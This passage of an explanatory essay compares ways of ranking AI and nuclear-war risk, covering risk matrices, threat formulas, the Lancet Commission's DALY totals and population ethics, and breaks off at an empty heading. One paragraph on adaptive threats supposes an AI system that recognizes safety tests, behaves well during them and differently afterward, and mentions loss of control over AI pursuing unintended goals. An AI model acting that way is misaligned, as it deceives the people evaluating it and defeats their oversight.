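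The 2025 edition of the US Annual Threat Assessment covered drug cartels and other criminal and terrorist groups before China and Russia. The order of its chapters isn't a risk ranking, and can reflect an administration's priorities as much as the expected harm. Cartels cause many deaths every year through drugs, while a nuclear war with Russia is unlikely in any one year but could kill hundreds of millions.

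The agencies have standard terms for likelihood, but these are too coarse for rare disasters. In the standards that American analysts follow, the lowest term, "remote" or "almost no chance", means 1–5%, and the next, "very unlikely", means 5–20%. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% and one who puts it at 4% would use the same term. The British intelligence scale also uses one term, "remote chance", for everything up to 5%, but the register splits that range into three bands.

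A narrative assessment still has advantages for a subject like AI. Analysts can describe a new capability, say how confident they are, explain what might change their minds and discuss how a rival might respond, all without inventing a number. But two careful readers could finish the same report with opposite rankings of AI and nuclear war, and the text would not show which of them had misread it.

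### RAND's six hazards

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis and colleagues, comes closer to comparing AI with nuclear war. It covers both, along with severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND for the assessment after a 2022 law required the department to assess global catastrophic risks.

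The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilization worldwide. It avoids two of the British register's main limits, because it counts deaths abroad fully and lists AI separately alongside nuclear war. The same researchers could ask similar questions about every hazard, such as what harm it might do, whether the risk is changing and what could reduce it.

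They found that the risks from human activity were generally growing or likely to grow over the next decade, while the chance of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption remained roughly constant. They treated AI as both a possible cause of catastrophe and a possible amplifier of other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. The public British risk register includes only the amplifying effects.

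RAND's assessment does not rank the six risks numerically. Only the natural hazards have a long historical record, so RAND could compare how the risks are changing and the quality of the evidence more confidently than the size of the risks. The finding that AI risk is growing doesn't place it above nuclear war, because a growing risk can still be smaller than a constant one.

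## The arithmetic of likelihood and severity scores

The British register plots each risk's likelihood and impact scores on a grid. Many organizations also combine the two scores into one number so that they can put every risk in a single list. They most often multiply the two, according to *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011). A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity gets 12 points.

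Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores are only ranks, like places in a race, and that multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Few people would multiply "high" by "moderate", but multiplying seems natural once each word has a number. On the British scale, the lower bound of each likelihood band is five times that of the band below it. A score of 4 therefore means a chance roughly 25 times as high as a score of 2, even though the score is only twice as high.

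### A reversal on the British bands

Suppose two risks have these chances and death tolls, and deaths are the only harm that counts.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within the horizon | 6% | 4.9% |
| Deaths if it happens | 210 | 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Severity score | 4 | 5 |
| Product of the scores | 16 | 15 |
| Expected deaths | 12.6 | 49,000 |

Anyone who multiplied the scores would rank A first, although B's expected loss is about 3,900 times as large. The UK government plots its scores without multiplying them, so the register does not contain this error. The example shows what would happen if a reader took the obvious next step. (The bands for deaths are those of the 2023 and 2025 editions.)

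Adding the scores would make more sense. On both scales, each band is about five times the one below it, so the scores work like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the chance by the number of deaths. A and B then tie at 8 points. A US Army matrix that Wall reproduces uses a weighted sum, with 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity, which puts B first by 4.2 to 4.0. Wall found no explanation for the weights. The three formulas give three different results, and none of them shows how far apart the risks are.

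Multiplying the scores can also rank rare, severe disasters too low. A risk that scores 3 for both likelihood and severity gets 9 points, while one that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity gets only 5, even though the rarer disaster's expected loss may be as large or far larger. Extinction from AI or nuclear war within a few years would be such a risk.

### One score for 2,000 deaths and for extinction

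The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed all eight billion. If more bands were added, each five times as wide as the last, an event that killed 10% of humanity would score 13 and extinction 14.

The lowest likelihood band has a similar problem, because it covers everything from 0.2% down to zero. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI and nuclear weapons by 2030 would all go in the same cell of the British matrix, so it could not show the 200-fold disagreement between superforecasters and domain experts about AI, or which of the two threats superforecasters ranked first.

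That cell's scores multiply to 5. The UK government's 2023 National Risk Register gave poor air quality a likelihood of 1–5% and a moderate impact, which score 3 each and multiply to 9. Officials could add more bands at both ends, but they would then have to decide which band fits a disaster that has never happened.

### Why grids misrank risks

Risk matrices can mislead even when no scores are multiplied. Most color their cells from green for low risk to red for high risk, and people rank risks by color. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzed such grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same color. When *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and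 Dinu, 2015) rated infections that patients can catch from donated blood, the risks in its "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. If a chart shows probability $p$ against harm $x$, all the risks with the same expected loss $E$ lie on a falling curve,

$$p=\frac{E}{x}.$$

The cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow this curve. A risk near the top corner of a lower-rated cell can therefore be larger than one near the bottom corner of a higher-rated cell. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high rating because each spill is bigger. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

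Cox also worked out how to color a risk matrix to avoid the worst errors. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Cox's other conditions are that a small increase in risk should not turn green directly into red, and that equal risks should get the same color, at least at the extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument step by step.

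Only one coloring of a three-by-three grid meets all these conditions. Every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity is green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow. Even the most severe disasters are green if they fall in the lowest likelihood band, because that band includes chances close to zero. This is acceptable if harm has a fixed maximum, as it does in Cox's proof. On a severity scale with no upper limit, a green cell could include a substantial chance of extinction.

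Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards that become less frequent as they become more severe. In Cox's example, both scales run from 0 to 1, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A two-by-two grid divides each scale into low and high at 0.5. A hazard rates low if both values are low, and medium if only one is high.

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
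| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

With these figures, every hazard rated medium is smaller than every hazard rated low. Anyone who used the matrix to judge which of two such hazards was larger would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

Likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated to some degree in lists of national threats, because small cyberattacks are common and large wars are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.81) in their blood data, yet the matrix still put the real infections into categories in the right order. They could produce a reversal only by adding invented cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. Cox proved that a matrix can do worse than chance, but didn't show how often this happens in practice.

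Even a correct ranking can lead to poor spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that buying measures from the top of a priority list may not give the best combination when their benefits are correlated. Suppose the top two measures against a pandemic depend on the same test for the pathogen. If the test fails, both fail. A planner who wants to be sure of some protection might do better to replace one with a lower-ranked measure that doesn't need the test.

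### Attackers who respond to defenses

For terrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security and others have used a formula with three factors:

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Threat}\times\text{Vulnerability}\times\text{Consequence}.$$

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. If an attack has a 10% chance of being attempted and a 50% chance of succeeding, and success would kill 1,000 people, the risk is 50 expected deaths.

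Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that methods based on this formula can be a poor guide to spending, mainly because the factors affect one another. Suppose new guards halve the chance that an attack on a train station would succeed. If the other factors stay the same, the risk at that station halves. But attackers may notice the guards and choose another station, which would lower the threat at the guarded station and raise it elsewhere.

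Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the officials' own ranking can also affect what attackers do. If attackers avoid the attacks that officials consider most likely, because they expect strong defenses there, those attacks never happen. If attackers instead trust the officials' judgment of which attack would work best, they carry out whichever one is at the top of the list, so a random list would have been just as accurate.

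Keeping the ranking secret doesn't remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attack one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and 60% at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B, the easier target, and recommends concentrating the defenses there.

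Now suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the terrorist attacks B. Otherwise the terrorist attacks A, with a 30% chance of success. The expected numbers of lives saved are

$$\text{defending B only: } 0.6\times900{,}000=540{,}000$$

$$\text{defending both: } 0.6\times800{,}000+0.4\times0.3\times800{,}000=576{,}000.$$

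Defending both ports is now better, although the ports have not changed. The probability of an attack on A is 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what the terrorist can learn. Brown and Cox therefore recommend considering the range of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox has also proposed models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defense before choosing which to use.

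The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommended keeping the three factors while "fully appreciating the complexity" of each one in the case of terrorism. It wrote the relationship as Risk = f(T, V, C), which does not require multiplying them. It also advised the department to develop strong expertise in social science. According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the review found the framework generally appropriate but its use often deficient. It considered the department's analysis of natural disasters mature but found that other areas needed substantial improvement.

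### Nuclear states, people misusing AI, and AI systems

Brown and Cox write about terrorists, and their objection applies to some AI and nuclear risks much more than others. If one nuclear-armed country builds missile defenses, a rival may respond by building more missiles, so an attempt to reduce vulnerability can increase the threat. Deterrence also links the factors, because leaders are less likely to attack if they expect devastating retaliation. The objection matters less for false alarms, since engineers can use a radar system's record to estimate how often it fails. It still applies to the leader's decision whether to launch, which depends partly on what each side believes about the other.

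People who misuse AI are the closest match to Brown and Cox's terrorists. If one company's AI model refuses to help with a pathogen, they can try another company's model, or one they can run on their own computers. Counting refusals would then overstate how much the safeguard reduced the risk. AI could also help attackers learn in advance which plans would fail, the kind of research that changed the best defense in the port example. The objection is weaker for mass fraud, because when thousands of criminals make millions of attempts, the total may be steady enough to estimate from past cases, at least until the technology changes.

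An AI system that pursues its own goals and recognizes a safety test might deliberately behave well during the test and differently afterward, so the results would make it look safer than it was. Test results could also mislead without any plan by the system. If developers keep retraining a system until it passes a test, it may learn to pass that test without becoming safer elsewhere. Other AI accidents would come from ordinary mistakes, and analysts could treat those more like equipment failures.

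Adaptation therefore makes both nuclear and AI risks harder to estimate, and it isn't clear which it affects more. A ranking can also become outdated when governments act on it, because attackers and rival states may adapt to the new defenses.

### When a matrix is good enough

Defenders of matrices often accept Cox's criticisms but argue a matrix is still useful for planning and discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, repeats Cox's list of limitations but says matrices can be very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting complex data concisely. Vatanpour and colleagues think building a matrix can prompt staff to discuss what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. They want the results to inform decisions without determining them.

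Another common defense of risk matrices is that there is too little data for anything more precise. Wall replies that experts would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model than filling in a matrix. Choosing a band in a matrix also requires a rough estimate of probability. But the lack of data is a fair reason to use wide bands, as long as nobody later treats the scores as measurements.

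The defense is strongest when people use the matrix to prepare for each risk, not to choose between them. A local council needs to know that a pandemic could overwhelm its hospitals, but its plans may be much the same for 50,000 deaths nationally as for 500,000, so the missing upper bands do little harm. The exact score may not matter much in such cases either. Wolters Kluwer, a publishing and software company, advises spending less time on whether to score a probability 3 or 4 and more on working out how accidents could happen and whether the safeguards are reliable.

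A matrix can also rank one risk above another when the first is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity, because its expected loss is then larger however wide the bands are. In the UK government's 2026 matrix, a pandemic ranks above a nuclear war between other countries in this way, at least in harm to Britain. When one risk is more likely and the other more severe, the bands alone may not show which has the larger expected loss.

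The evidence for the benefits of risk matrices is mostly practitioners' experience, since Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Matrices also don't help much with ranking AI against nuclear war, because the disasters in dispute all fall in the top severity band.

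## Measuring unlike harms on one scale

Risk matrices put the worst AI and nuclear disasters in the same top band. Analysts can compare threats of any size by using a common unit of harm with no upper limit, such as money. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure that economists infer mostly from the extra pay people accept for slightly riskier jobs. At that price, a billion deaths would cost more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. A price based on small risks to individual workers probably means little at that scale.

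Health researchers more often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* used DALYs to compare AI and nuclear war with obesity, smoking and 13 other threats.

### What a DALY counts

One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The total for a disease or disaster has two parts:

$$\text{DALYs}=\text{years of life lost}+\text{years lived with disability}.$$

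Someone who dies with 50 years of life expectancy left adds 50 DALYs. Someone who lives for ten years with an illness adds ten times the illness's weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). At a weight of 0.2, that is two DALYs, so 25 such patients count as much as that one death. The weights come largely from surveys in which people judge which of two imaginary patients is healthier.

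The unit works well for ordinary disease. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), from the Global Burden of Disease Study, covers 204 countries and territories. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories* extends such estimates to 2050 using forecasts of income, education, fertility and exposure to health risks. It compares the most likely future with ones in which certain risks disappear. Researchers can forecast the burden of obesity this way because they have decades of data on body weight and disease, but they have no such data for an AI catastrophe.

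DALYs also leave out harms other than lost health. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but kept everyone healthy, the harm would come to zero DALYs. Carlsmith would still count that as a disaster, since his last two premises concern humanity's loss of power, whether or not many people die.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

*The Lancet* announced the Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, chaired it with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) named subjects including pandemics, climate change, conflict and antimicrobial resistance, but not AI. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary by the American think tank CSIS of an interview with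 Murray before the Commission's report came out, calls malicious use of AI a "wildcard".

The commissioners considered hundreds of possible threats and chose 17 that governments, funders and industry could realistically reduce, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). They put malicious AI and nuclear conflict in a separate tier because only these two seemed capable of causing human extinction by 2100. The other 15 include air pollution, high blood pressure and conventional war.

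According to news reports, every threat on the list could cause the loss of more than a billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) between 2025 and 2100, compared with about half a billion from COVID-19.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
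| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The totals measure the harm that policy could change. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* measures each threat in "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, the difference in harm between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C. The 1.89 billion DALYs are therefore the difference in harm between those two futures. They exclude harms that are hard to measure, such as displacement and drought.

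The totals can't be added together. The Commission calculated each one separately, so a person whose poor education contributed to obesity could count under both (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

The Commission left out some threats for reasons unrelated to how bad they would be. It excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to strike this century. It excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because nobody has created any and it is too early to quantify the danger. An AI system able to take over the world doesn't exist yet either, but forecasters had already estimated the risk from AI.

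The Commission's work contains two rankings. Obesity comes first by avoidable DALYs, while malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top of its pyramid of threats. A World Health Summit workshop promised to help participants turn the Commission's method into national investment priorities, but a health ministry's priorities could be very different depending on which ranking it followed. Neither ranking includes the cost of reducing a threat, which a ministry would also need to know.

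### Whether the totals include probability

A total for nuclear war could be the harm a war would cause, or that harm multiplied by the chance of a war. Europa Press reports that the nuclear figures, 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths, account for both impact and likelihood. It gives no death toll for AI.

The Commission's figure of 133 million deaths supports this, because even the smallest war between India and Pakistan in Xia and colleagues' study could kill about twice as many people. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports that the Commission considered outcomes from no deaths to extinction. An average of 133 million makes sense only if most of the futures it covers contain no large nuclear war. For example, a 5% chance of a war that killed 2.7 billion people would give about 135 million expected deaths.

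The Commission also expects 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100. It may have calculated the two figures differently, but they illustrate how a disaster that probably won't happen can have a larger expected loss than one that almost certainly will.

Calling the totals for obesity and nuclear war both "avoidable" makes them look more alike than they are. Everyone expects obesity to cause a great deal of illness, so its total may mostly reflect how much policy could reduce that illness. The total for nuclear war may be close to the whole expected loss, because the best future is presumably one with no nuclear war. But governments can't be sure of preventing every nuclear war, whatever they spend.

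### Which forecast is behind the AI total

The Commission had no record of AI catastrophes to model, so it used forecasts. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) traces the Commission's odds to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.4% chance and AI specialists gave it 3%. Anderson doesn't say which figure the Commission used to calculate its DALYs.

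As a rough calculation, suppose extinction would kill nine billion people who each had 50 years left, a loss of 450 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of that gives an expected loss of 1.8 billion DALYs. The specialists' 3% gives 13.5 billion, which is much closer to the Commission's 10.4 billion. Cribb writes that AI experts collectively put the risk at 10%, but that would give 45 billion, more than four times the Commission's total.

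Smaller catastrophes would add to these amounts. If each killed a billion people, the total would be about 2.6 billion DALYs using the superforecasters' medians and 18 billion using the specialists'. The Commission's figure is between these two totals.

In the comparison with nuclear war, however, the Commission's totals look more like the superforecasters' medians, which give AI and nuclear weapons nearly equal expected deaths if each smaller catastrophe again kills a billion people. The specialists' medians imply 330 million expected deaths from AI and about 120 million from nuclear weapons, a ratio of almost three to one. The published totals don't show whether the Commission combined the two groups, used means instead of medians, or modeled the harm from AI and nuclear war in different ways.

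If the AI total is proportional to the odds of extinction, switching to the other group's odds changes the total by a factor of 7.5.

| Odds behind the 10.4 billion DALYs | Total with the other group's odds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | 1.4 billion | Below climate change |
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 78 billion | More than three times obesity |

The actual change would probably be a little smaller, since the groups disagreed less about AI catastrophes short of extinction.

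Using the superforecasters' forecasts for both threats, instead of the specialists', could also put nuclear conflict ahead of AI. The specialists' medians imply about seven times as many expected deaths from AI as the superforecasters' do, but less than three times as many from nuclear weapons. If the published totals use the specialists' forecasts, switching to the superforecasters' would cut AI's total to about 1.5 billion DALYs and nuclear conflict's to about 3.6 billion.

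### Whether a gap of 11% means anything

The AI total is 11% higher than the nuclear one. A commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) took this to mean that *The Lancet* considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and its headline made the stronger claim that AI is more likely to destroy humanity.

If the AI total rests on a 3% chance of extinction, lowering that chance to 2.7% would make the two threats equal. The AI specialists disagreed so widely that a difference of 0.3 percentage points is far too small to be meaningful.

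The nuclear total is no more certain. Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives about 70 lost years per death, which is more than a person of average age has left. The Commission may have assumed that famine would kill many children, or included years of illness among survivors. If the figure were 79 years per death, nuclear conflict would have the larger total. The amount of soot that burning cities would produce is also disputed, and it could change the estimated death toll by a much larger proportion.

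The two totals are therefore best treated as a tie. Cribb reports that the Commission called its own conclusion about the two threats "tenuous", so it apparently saw the weakness too.

Other evidence does give the headline's claim about extinction some support. Both groups in the tournament rated AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. A DALY total can't show this, because it also includes catastrophes that most people would survive.

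### What counts as malicious AI

Under "malicious AI", the Commission's report, which Cribb quotes at length, includes engineered diseases, attacks on governments and financial systems, and the possibility that people lose control of highly capable AI systems that act on their own and pursue goals nobody intended. An AI system that escaped human control because of a training mistake would therefore belong to this category, although the phrase "malicious AI" suggests people using AI to do harm. The iFeng commentary gives a narrower account, saying that the Commission considers bioweapons the only way AI could cause extinction.

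It is less clear which of these pathways the 10.4 billion DALYs include. Forecasters in the tournament gave odds of extinction caused by AI in general, not only by people misusing it, so a total based on those odds would already include loss of control. If two-thirds of that risk came from loss of control, the total for malicious use alone would be about 3.5 billion DALYs, well below nuclear conflict. If the Commission instead based its total only on AI-designed diseases, adding loss of control would put AI clearly ahead. Because the gap between the two threats is 11%, their order can depend on which pathways are counted under AI.

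Pandemics pose a similar problem. The list has an entry for natural pandemics and treats engineered ones mainly as a result of AI. A pandemic caused by a virus that a terrorist group made without AI would not fit under either heading.

### People who would never exist

Extinction is hard to measure in any unit that counts harm to people, because it also prevents later generations from existing. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) count lost health only among people who exist, so the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the total.

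A simple comparison of two futures could even count the absence of people as a benefit. The Commission argues for education partly because it slows population growth, and fewer people means less illness. Extinction would reduce illness far more. The Commission's baseline forecast is 246 billion DALYs from all causes between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.3 billion a year. If everyone died in 2050, about 160 billion DALYs of ordinary illness would not occur before 2100. An analyst who subtracted one future's total from the other's would deduct those 160 billion from the 450 billion lost in the extinction.

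In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war.

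Whether these later people count can decide how AI and nuclear weapons rank. Let $D$ be the average number of deaths in a catastrophe short of extinction, and let $V$ be the value of all the people that extinction would prevent, measured in deaths. The expected loss from a hazard is

$$P(\text{smaller catastrophe})\times D+P(\text{extinction})\times(8\text{ billion}+V).$$

Nuclear weapons rank first on the superforecasters' medians if $D$ is two billion and $V$ is zero. But AI's median extinction probability is higher, so its total rises faster as $V$ increases. The two totals are equal when $V$ is about 6.2 billion, which is less than one more generation. The table shows the results for several views of the future, assuming in every row but the last that about 130 million births a year would continue.

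| Weight given to later people | $V$ | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nuclear weapons |
| Each birth counts 3% less per year of delay | 4.3 billion | Nuclear weapons |
| Each birth counts 1.5% less per year of delay | 8.7 billion | AI |
| Full weight, but extinction is likely within centuries | 65 billion | AI |
| Full weight, and a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years | 10 million billion | AI |

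The last figure comes from Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2013 to argue that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk has enormous value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a similar view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They see no reason to give less weight to the wellbeing of people who live later.

Other philosophers think later people can matter without it being bad if they never exist. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality concerns making people happy, not creating more people who would be happy. On this view, someone who never exists misses nothing and has no complaint. Extinction is still terrible because it kills eight billion people, but $V$ is zero or close to it.

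Critics reply that the same reasoning seems to permit creating a person who would only ever suffer, since that person too would otherwise never have existed. Defenders answer that the suffering person would exist and have a complaint, while the happy person who was never born would not. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference can be justified.

Samuel Scheffler and David Thorstad take positions in between. Scheffler argues that much of what living people value, such as research, traditions and families, depends on humanity continuing after them. This gives them a reason to fear extinction beyond their own deaths, but not one that grows with the number of future people. Thorstad grants that future people count but doubts that there will be so many. If every century carried the 1 in 6 risk that Ord gives for this one, humanity could expect only about five more centuries, which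 is the basis for the table's figure of 65 billion. That figure is still ten times the number needed to rank AI first.

Economists often discount the future, and the order in the table depends on whether the discount rate is above or below about 2.1% a year. In 1928 the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later. William Nordhaus has used a rate of about 1.5% in climate models, partly to match how people actually save and invest.

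Some views that value the long term don't rank AI first. A nuclear war could leave survivors who never rebuild, and most of the future would be lost in that case too. If more than about 14% of the smaller catastrophes of either kind ended this way, nuclear weapons would again rank first on the superforecasters' medians, which make such catastrophes more likely from nuclear weapons than from AI. Someone who expects most future lives to be bad, as a few philosophers do, would also reach a different answer, because $V$ would be negative.

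The Commission avoids choosing a value for $V$ by giving the two extinction threats their own tier. This shows that it considers extinction special, but not how many DALYs lost to obesity it would accept to avoid a slightly higher chance of extinction.

### Ranking by several criteria

Analysts can also keep the harms separate and ask people to weigh them. In 2001, Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for doing this, designed for groups of citizens or officials who have to rank very different risks.

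First, analysts sort the risks into categories and choose the attributes that people care about, such as the average number of deaths, the worst plausible event and how well scientists understand the risk. They then write a short summary of each risk using the same attributes, with low and high estimates. Participants study the summaries and rank the risks alone. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the analysts use these weights to calculate a second ranking for each person. People whose two rankings conflict can think about why. The participants then discuss the risks in groups, agree on a joint ranking, and can privately revise their own.

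The researchers tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at an invented middle school. Their direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the weights they gave to the risks' attributes. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about how important the attributes were. Most participants were satisfied with the result.

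That is encouraging evidence for the method, but the school risks were much easier to describe than AI or nuclear war. Analysts could estimate accidents and illnesses among pupils from records. People who weigh harms differently may also agree on a ranking more easily when one risk is worse than another in several ways.

Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis, who later led RAND's study of global catastrophic risks, applied the method to homeland security. They compared ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic influenza, oil spills, anthrax attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a terrorist nuclear explosion. Their work shows that analysts can describe natural disasters, accidents and attacks with the same set of attributes. However, a terrorist bomb in one city would be much smaller than a nuclear war, and a cyberattack is only one way AI could do harm.

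Weights matter more when different hazards are worst on different criteria. The next table combines the Commission's DALY totals with the superforecasters' 2022 medians. On each criterion, the worst of the three hazards scores 100 and the others score in proportion to it. Obesity scores zero for both sudden catastrophe and extinction.

| Criterion | AI | Nuclear weapons | Obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
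| Avoidable DALYs | 45 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of killing 10% of humanity within five years | 53 | 100 | 0 |
| Chance of extinction | 100 | 19 | 0 |

Each hazard's overall score is the weighted average of its three scores. Suppose three people each give one criterion 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each.

| Criterion with 60% of the weight | AI | Nuclear weapons | Obesity | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
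| Avoidable DALYs | 58 | 48 | 60 | Obesity |
| Chance of killing 10% of humanity | 61 | 72 | 20 | Nuclear weapons |
| Chance of extinction | 80 | 39 | 20 | AI |

Each person ranks a different threat first, using the same facts. They could stop arguing about the forecasts and discuss why they care more about one kind of harm than another.

Someone who gives extinction a weight of 60% and DALYs 20% is saying that a 0.38% chance of extinction, the highest in the table, matters three times as much as 23.1 billion DALYs. Few people would know whether they agreed without thinking about the actual amounts. The criteria also overlap, since everyone killed in an extinction counts toward all three.

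Separate criteria let a group add one for harms that DALYs miss, such as a permanent loss of human control. But someone still has to fill in the summary for AI, and discussion may not produce an agreed figure, as the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project showed. A group split between two estimates could rank the threats once with each to find out whether its members also disagree about values.

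## Threats that act through one another

If an AI system mistook a rocket for an incoming missile and a president launched a nuclear strike in response, nuclear weapons would cause the deaths, but the AI's error would have contributed to the war. Whether a ranking counts such cases under AI, nuclear war or both can change which threat comes first.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that today's AI could cause a nuclear war even if people formally stay in charge. It could give leaders warnings, images and reports faster than they can absorb them, and some of this material would be false or lack context. This could lead to war without AI launching a weapon or recommending a strike.

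Slovic and Lin think leaders would handle this badly because people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect called psychic numbing. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6%, in a separate group, when it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate.

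The experiment is good evidence that accurate information doesn't guarantee good judgment. But it tested ordinary citizens and didn't involve AI, so the claim that AI would worsen leaders' judgment is still an inference. The side-by-side result suggests one way it could. If AI planning tools gave a president more nuclear options, the worst ones might make the others seem acceptable.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report, which the military had used AI to help produce, said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) criticizes the technology industry for paying more attention to imaginary disasters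 than to this one. It is as hard to judge how close this incident came to war as it is for the Cold War near misses.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war through cyberattacks. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, points out that some command systems and sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a country finds one of them disabled, it may think an enemy is trying to destroy its ability to retaliate. AI makes such attacks cheaper, and the victim may not know who carried them out.

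An AI race between states could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI malfunctioned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make them fear falling permanently behind. If a country believed that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missiles, it might be quicker to use them in a crisis. However, Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would be reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival over its data centers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a very advanced AI.

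Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, argues in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI can speed up weapon design mainly for countries with extensive test data, which already have nuclear weapons. If he is right, AI adds to nuclear risk mostly by making the use of existing weapons more likely, and only slightly by helping new states acquire them.

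### Where AI could lower the risk

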